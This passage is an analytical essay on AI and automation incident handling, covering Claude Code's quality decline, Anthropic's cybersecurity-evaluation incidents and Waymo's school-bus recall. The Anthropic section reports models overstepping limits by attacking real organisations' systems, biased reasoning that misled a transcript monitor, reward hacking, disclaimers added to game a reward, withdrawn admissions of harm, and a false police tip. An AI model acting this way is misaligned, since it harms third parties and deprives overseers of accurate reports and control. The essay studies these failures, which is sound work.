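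Cherny's later comments support this possibility. He read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions were already on high effort. He found that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, which he said his team was investigating with the model team, and suggested switching it off in the meantime. Some users reported that this restored the old quality, but at least one saw no improvement.

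The post-mortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's comparison of the two accounts, suggests that the deletion bug or the effort default may explain what Cherny saw, or that his theory failed under further investigation. The effort default can't explain it in sessions already set to high. The deletion bug was active at the time, but it removed earlier reasoning, which is different from producing none on the current turn. Anthropic has not explained this part of the decline.

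Vanik's explanation was that Anthropic had cut reasoning when its servers were busy and then hidden the evidence by removing reasoning from the logs. Cherny replied that the removal affected only the display, and Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Vanik's figures don't clearly support the theory either. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was lower outside working hours than during them, although it was also low in some busy evening hours.

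The logs have other weaknesses. Vanik's team went from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to ten or more in March, so the agent was doing different work. The report also counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. Each prompt normally needs at least one request, which suggests that some of February's data is missing. The audit is strong evidence that one team's experience got much worse, but it is weak evidence of the cause.

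### Whether the 2025 remedies would have helped

Anthropic had faced a similar problem seven months earlier. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) blamed bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models:

- A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August and 16% at the peak on 31 August.
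- A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

The model's parameters did not cause the problem then either, and complaints again contradicted each other because bugs overlapped. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating user feedback.

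Those production checks could have helped Anthropic rule out the API quickly in 2026, but they would not have caught the deletion bug, because the API was correctly carrying out the harness's repeated requests to discard reasoning. A check would have found the bug only if it had run the public version of Claude Code, left a session idle for over an hour and then continued it for several turns.

More sensitive evaluations should have caught the word limit, since a broader set did catch it after launch. It is harder to judge whether they would have helped with the effort default, because Anthropic's tests had detected a loss of quality and the mistake was deciding that users would accept it. Better feedback tools might have shortened the argument. In 2026 Anthropic again said that users who sent reports or reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

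### New controls, and whether they held

Anthropic's new measures apply to prompts and default settings the kind of change control that companies often reserve for code. It promised to:

- run a broad set of evaluations on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue line-by-line ablations;
- restrict changes meant for one model to that model;
- add soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release, along with broader evaluations and gradual rollouts, for any change that might reduce intelligence;
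- have more staff use the exact public build;
- improve its automated code reviewer and make prompt changes easier to audit.

The first two measures address the word limit directly. A gradual rollout might have exposed the effort problem by letting Anthropic compare users on medium effort with users still on high. Having staff use the public build would have been less reliable for catching the deletion bug, because the display change hid it there too. Automated review is more promising. When Anthropic reran its automated review on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. However, this was only one known bug, and Anthropic didn't report how many false alarms the same setup would raise.

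Evidence since April is mostly about code. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 releases between 20 April and 18 September, nearly one a day, which is too many for each change to have a long soak period one after another. By mid-2026, according to Willison, Anthropic was releasing new features to its employees first, and people still reviewed critical changes by hand. The team had also cut the system prompt by 80%. The shorter prompt has fewer lines that can interact with each other, but the cut was itself a very large prompt change.

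By November, Claude was writing and reviewing about 90% of Claude Code's code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the team's aim as the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. Citing that post, *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merged changes had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted a fifth more changes than before.

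paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. These come from one developer's projects, but they are a reason to doubt that more reviews by the same model will catch everything. The revert rate also counts only faults that somebody has noticed and decided to undo. The lower effort default would not have counted against it for the five weeks in which Anthropic still thought it was a good idea.

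## Anthropic revises its explanation of unauthorised actions by Claude

Anthropic had traced Claude Code's decline to the harness. In July 2026 it gave a similar explanation for a more serious failure, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during tests, but it revised that explanation within six weeks.

The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure a model's hacking ability before release so that Anthropic can design suitable safeguards. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic runs these tests without the filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. This is safe only if the test environment is isolated. Anthropic told Claude that its environment was a simulation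 with no internet access, but the environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs it searched. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Two of the affected organisations had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

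In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In another, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, ended up inside a security company's systems while pursuing a fictional target. In the last, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target and attacked an unrelated company.

The search had missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

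### The first explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic had told Claude that it was offline and instructed it to attack something, but had not said where it could look for the flag. A model in that position might "arguably reasonably" mistake a real system for part of the exercise. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

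This explanation implied that the workflow needed changes, such as properly sealed tests, live monitoring and clearer prompts. Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. The explanation also affected how the press described the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their test environment.

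But a false belief about being in a simulation could not explain all three incidents. Anthropic's July report said that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and kept attacking. The report also criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, regardless of what it believed. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain those actions.

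On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models in addition to the operational failure. The first was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The second was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the test set-up had contributed. It developed the finding on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which calls the first fault "biased reasoning".

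### Testing what the models said they believed

In July, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning to establish what they believed. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 each saw a single piece of evidence from the incident and judged whether it came from a real or simulated system. They judged 79% of the evidence to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Some of this gap is legitimate, because Anthropic had told the model in the incident that it was in a simulation, and a person told the same thing would also discount signs of realism. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but not how much of the gap came from the model's bias and how much from the misleading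 prompt.

The stronger evidence came from replay tests, in which Anthropic edited what the model could see partway through a run. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, Anthropic added signs that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting only because it thought nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

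When Anthropic made a stronger edit, adding a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5's behaviour is better described as reckless than as an honest mistake, because it mostly stopped when told unambiguously that it was affecting real systems but often continued when only the model itself had said that it might be.

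Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on what it was told about permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the company was a long-established business. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had assumed it was authorised, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of replays.

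The replays also undermined the most encouraging part of the July report. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, the model would have about an even chance of doing so within 120 actions. If its successive decisions were closely linked, it might never back off. Anthropic does not know how closely the decisions are linked.

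Questioning the models gave further reason to distrust their statements. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged that they might in 13% of cases when asked the standard version of the question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity suggested that it might have had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic regards those results as inconclusive.

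Anthropic says it still trusts self-reports, meaning the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Replays also have weaknesses. Another Claude model had to invent the outside systems' responses, and most replays started partway through a run, so the model being tested may have been continuing a pattern from earlier in the run. Language models also did much of the grading.

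The revised explanation is still mostly Anthropic's assessment of itself. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, so that METR could investigate the incidents independently. In a separate review that METR published on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a broader report from August. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report.

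### Changes to the test environment

Although Anthropic blamed the model, it still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The fourth incident is the clearest example of a workflow fault. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command to do so from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

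Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones. Before restarting them, it moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and introduced a live monitor that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside evaluators who use models with reduced safeguards to follow rules that it now applies to itself. Anthropic asks them to:

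- run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation;
- confirm that each exercise can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere;
- state which systems and actions are in scope;
- write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access");
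- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of scope.

The rule about instructions addresses an obvious fault in the original prompt. A model that discovers that it is not isolated, as the prompt claimed, still has not learned what it is allowed to do, so it needs an instruction that applies even when the isolation fails.

Instructions may become less effective during a long run, however. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These replays began after the model had already started to go wrong, so a limit in the original prompt might work better by preventing it from starting. But the longest run lasted about 34 hours, and an instruction given at the beginning may not remain effective for that long.

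Giving the model an acceptable way to stop may help more. Anthropic edited the research model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where its target went offline, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, when it was already considering whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

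The fault in the model can also weaken a check in the workflow. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated claims that everything was simulated had led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning everywhere would make the monitor miss other cases. It would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. The new live monitor caught these behaviours reliably in Anthropic's tests.

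### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic simulated the incidents and tested eight of its models on them. In the first test, the only solution to an exercise was outside its stated scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action. In the second, the model could not finish an ordinary coding or engineering task without testing or crossing the boundary of its environment.

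| Model | Severely harmful action (% of runs) | Attempt to cross the boundary (% of runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Anthropic emphasises that its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, do much better than Mythos 5. They also did better than the older models on the boundary test, but on the first test both took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on the first test, so beating it is a low standard.

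The rates are hard to interpret. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their results give limited evidence of how they would behave if they were unsure whether it was real.

Biased reasoning had declined across Anthropic's models before the company began tracking it closely, which it did only because of this investigation, so the improvement isn't evidence that its response to the incidents worked, either. Anthropic responded directly by adding the new simulations to its pre-release testing. Its earlier tests had never included a cyber exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within its scope.

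### Looking for the cause in training

If a model has a fault, its developer also has to ask what produced it, because the same process will train the next model. Much of Claude's reinforcement learning uses environments, which are practice tasks scored automatically. A badly built environment may be impossible to complete honestly, or may give full marks for a trick. Training then reinforces the trick, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Repairing the finished model would leave the faulty environment in place.

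Anthropic had been dealing with such faults for months before it discovered the incidents. In February it rolled back three days of training on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and had learned to add excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments before continuing because the model could otherwise have learned the same habits again.

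By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. Anthropic says it flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

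Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Better detection alone would not solve this, because the automated monitors had already flagged these environments. Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and also wants to make the monitors more precise.

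Anthropic tested whether such environments could produce dangerous behaviour by training a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. The experiment shows that training concentrated on exploitable environments can make a model prone to attacking outside systems. Anthropic suspects that the smaller number left in ordinary training partly caused the incidents, but the experiment does not show this.

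A direct search of the training records was less conclusive. Automated graders flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for five models. If training had been rewarding the habit, the rate would probably have risen as training continued, but it generally did not. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was simulated, which it was. Anthropic found no single root cause, but suggests that so much practice in simulations may lead its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

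Anthropic did find a decision that it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose the second. The first included a few early "alignment environments", in which the model might face an impossible task and earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version left them out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable.

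Anthropic now calls removing those environments "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". The choice resembles OpenAI's decision to launch its sycophantic GPT-4o, since in both cases the company gave more weight to evidence that people liked the model than to a weak warning. Anthropic's warning was a measured result that could easily have been due to chance. But waiting for a statistically clear difference makes less sense when one possible mistake is much worse than the other, and a model that attacks strangers' systems does far more harm than one that is somewhat annoying to use.

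A later experiment supports the change of mind. Starting from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, Anthropic trained another version with a broader set of alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the starting checkpoint. This is good evidence that such training helps, but weaker evidence about the original decision, because the few early environments that Anthropic removed differed from the broader set it tested later.

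### More actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, these in evaluations and its own internal use. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, and that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was also modifying Claude's training. This time the company announced changes to both the workflow and the model from the start.

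In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. This happened before Anthropic introduced its August safeguards, so it doesn't show that they failed. But a monitor for unexpected internet access might not have helped, because the task required the model to visit real websites. Suspending live access removes the risk during internal evaluations, but it also makes it harder to test how a model behaves on the real web.

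The police learned of the tip when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. In July, Anthropic had notified the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents, but Philadelphia's police heard about the false tip 81 days after Claude sent it.

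## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, finished repairing a software fault that had made its cars drive past stopped school buses. A year later, the US vehicle-safety regulator opened an investigation into why the cars had kept passing the buses. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Waymo builds and runs its own system, but it also had to answer to a regulator that could demand its records and fine it for withholding them.

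An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged sign that swings out while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped.

### How an update set off an older rule

Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of what it calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, so a robotaxi blocking a city bus that is trying to leave its stop should move. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused no problems with stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September.

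The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then sent the car forward while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The two parts failed in combination, though each may have been reasonable by itself. The new predictions may have been more accurate overall, and getting out of a bus's way is usually right. *Fixes That Fail* describes entangled components that fail in a similar way.

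Waymo could have corrected the predictions, removed the older feature or rolled back the release. Its recall report doesn't discuss a rollback, which would have discarded any other improvements in the release. The remedy it describes gives waiting for a school bus with active signals priority over clearing the way for another vehicle. This looks robust, because a car that wrongly predicts it is blocking the bus should still wait, but it works only if the software detects that the signals are active.

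### A fix in October and a recall in December

The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation. One such event could have been an ordinary error. In October, engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses, which led them to the fault.

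On 17 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation in response to a media report about an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a robotaxi came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus and past its stop arm, near children who were getting off.

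The Atlanta event also took place on 22 September, but the recall report doesn't say whether it was the first known one. Early on, Waymo explained the Atlanta event differently, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. It said the bus had partly blocked a driveway and the robotaxi could not see the lights or the stop sign. If so, changing the car's priorities would not have been enough.

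On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered a hotfix, a software change released outside the normal schedule, and began analysing the comparative risk of the behaviour. After validating the change, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to conduct a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault and linked 12 citations to it, all from between 25 September and 14 November.

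The committee only had to decide whether the new software would be safer than the software already on the road, while the board had to decide whether to declare in a federal filing that the old software had a safety defect. A company can answer the first question well before the second, and delaying the hotfix until the board met would have left faulty cars on the road for longer.

NHTSA treated the decisions as separate too. In an email on 24 November, the head of its defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had developed a fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Safety Board decided eight days later, but the recall report doesn't say whether the email influenced the decision.

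The recall added a public record of the cause, the dates and the number of cars, and a stated remedy that NHTSA could later check. It did not change the cars, because Waymo had already updated them all. Waymo also had no other owners to notify, because it owned the whole fleet. The cars stayed in use, as many recalled medical devices do.

A company can also restrict how a system is used before changing the system itself. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA, the remedy was still under development, so Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

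### The request to stop driving at school times

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) demanded a restriction of this kind on 20 November 2025, three days after Waymo finished installing the fix. It wanted the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. This would change the workflow by keeping the cars off the road when most school buses were on it, but would leave the software as it was.

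Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), written by the district's lawyers, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a robotaxi passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five happened after 5 November, when, the district said, Waymo had assured it by letter that software updates were in place. The district therefore wanted the cars off the road during school bus hours until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law.

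The five violations happened while Waymo was still updating cars, so they are weaker evidence against the fix than violations after the update would be. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, so TechCrunch's report that the five came after 17 November, when the update was complete, can't be right. The dates do suggest that Waymo reassured the district too early, since it only began installing the fix on 5 November.

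Waymo refused. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its updated cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. In the recall report, Waymo said that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had kept working while its cars passed buses.

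Human drivers set a low standard in Austin. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that cameras on the district's 519 buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's cars had committed 24 by the middle of January, about five months into the school year. If other drivers passed buses illegally at a steady rate through the school year, they would have committed roughly 3,500 in that time, and Waymo's share would be about 0.7%.

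Whether that share is good depends on how often Waymo's cars meet stopped buses. If they made up 0.7% of the vehicles that did, they were about as bad as other vehicles. At 0.1% they were seven times worse, and at 3% they were much better. The pedestrian figure can't show which is true, because a car can be very safe on average and still have a dangerous fault in one situation.

The best argument for Waymo's position is that, without its cars, some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who are more likely to injure pedestrians if Peña's figure is right. The district also wanted a guarantee that the cars would never break a traffic law before it would let them return, and no company could honestly give one.

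But the comparison with humans overlooks that Waymo could have withdrawn every car with the fault in a single decision, whereas nobody can suspend thousands of unrelated motorists because some of them pass school buses. The case for withdrawing the cars was strongest between 30 October and 17 November, when Waymo knew about the fault and had not yet repaired all of them. A pause then could have ended when the repairs were finished, and Waymo would have lost a few weeks of service at school times.

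By the time the district made its demand, it and Waymo disagreed mostly about whether the fix worked, and there was hardly any evidence either way. A shorter pause while Waymo gathered evidence would have been easier to justify than either side's position. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars instead of pausing, as Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He also asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating if its software keeps breaking road rules.

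Waymo has accepted limits in other cases. It restricted freeway driving in June 2026, and it tightened its weather-related limits after a car drove into a flooded road, as The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) describes. It had no finished remedy in either case, whereas in Austin it thought it had one.

That distinction became harder to defend on 1 December, when, according to Sneed in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*, a robotaxi passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo announced the recall four days later but still declined to suspend service.

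In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. A parking lot is a good place to check whether a car recognises different buses, but it may not reproduce the traffic around a bus on a busy street, or everything that happens when the software refers an uncertain case to a person.

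### The remote worker's answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, used video to reconstruct the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The road had two lanes in each direction and no barrier between opposing traffic. The bus was picking up students, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The robotaxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

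The robotaxi's software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give driverless cars information or advice. While the robotaxi waited, a fourth car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

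The November remedy could have worked as intended here and still not prevented the violation. It requires the car to wait if the bus has active signals, even if the car seems to be blocking somebody. If the software accepts the worker's answer about whether the signals are active, the incorrect "No" removes the requirement to wait.

Remote assistance is part of the workflow, so this failure might need a different kind of repair. The NTSB has not said why the worker answered "No". The worker may have had a poor view, misread the scene or misunderstood the question. The prompt asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" doesn't show which one the worker doubted. Splitting the question would help make that clear. Waymo could also require a second person to confirm any "No", or program the car to stay put whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm,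 whatever the worker says. These checks would sometimes make a car wait unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than passing children who are boarding a bus.

The driving software may also have contributed to the failure. It had stopped the car correctly, but it needed help to identify a school bus in clear weather and daylight. If it recognised school buses more reliably, it would need to send fewer questions, and fewer would be answered wrongly.

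Even rare mistakes by remote workers can add up across a fleet. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software asks for help at one stopped bus in 100 and that workers wrongly answer "No" 2% of the time. Those wrong answers would cause cars to pass one stopped bus in 5,000. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses every school day would commit about one such violation a week, and changing the car's priorities would not reduce that number.

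NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in a letter of 3 December titled *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for deciding that a car could proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the remote workers' interface. The answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the event in Austin. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote workers, according to School Bus Fleet.

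### Judging the remedy by later incidents

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. These are nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). As in any recall query, NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate. It will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

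Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing, in which the agency refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says that "a majority" of those identified in the earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The total is confidential. NHTSA closed the earlier evaluation and replaced it with the query, which could lead it to demand a new or expanded recall but is not a finding that the fix failed.

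Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

Both statements could be true, but neither gives the rate at which cars pass stopped buses. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly number fell from 2.2 to 0.8. If Waymo had also put more cars on the road, the improvement per car would be even larger. But if most of the later incidents happened in the first few weeks after the fix, the fix may have done little at first.

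Austin's early figures are too small to show whether the fix worked. The district counted 19 violations by 14 November and 24 by mid-January, which leaves five after the fix, although Education Week (2026) gives a total of 23 later in January. If schools were closed for about three of the eight weeks between the fix and mid-January, the old rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about eight. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would have been about a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer.

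The absence of citations since March is more encouraging. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between then and the query, and at the old Austin rate Waymo could have expected about 30 violations there. If the district's cameras and police continued to work as before, chance can't explain a fall to zero citations. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and pursue it, so Waymo's cars could regularly pass stopped buses that have no cameras without being cited. And if Waymo improved the software again after November, as its reply suggests, the absence of citations may be due to those later changes rather than the remedy in the recall.

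Miles driven would be a better basis for comparison than weeks, but still a poor one. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and many of those miles would have been at times or places with no school buses. The most useful denominator is the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. NHTSA asked for that number for every vehicle in December 2025, but it is not in the public record. Without it, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the cars became less likely to pass a stopped bus, or whether they were ever better than human drivers.

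A rate would still combine different causes. The November fix could have ended every violation caused by the old priority rule, but the district would still see violations if remote workers kept giving wrong answers. Waymo could separate the causes by checking its logs to see whether each car moved because it seemed to be blocking another vehicle, failed to detect the signals, or acted on a worker's answer. It could also run the repaired software on the sensor data from earlier violations. NHTSA has asked for much of the information needed, including the software version in each incident and the time of any request for remote help.

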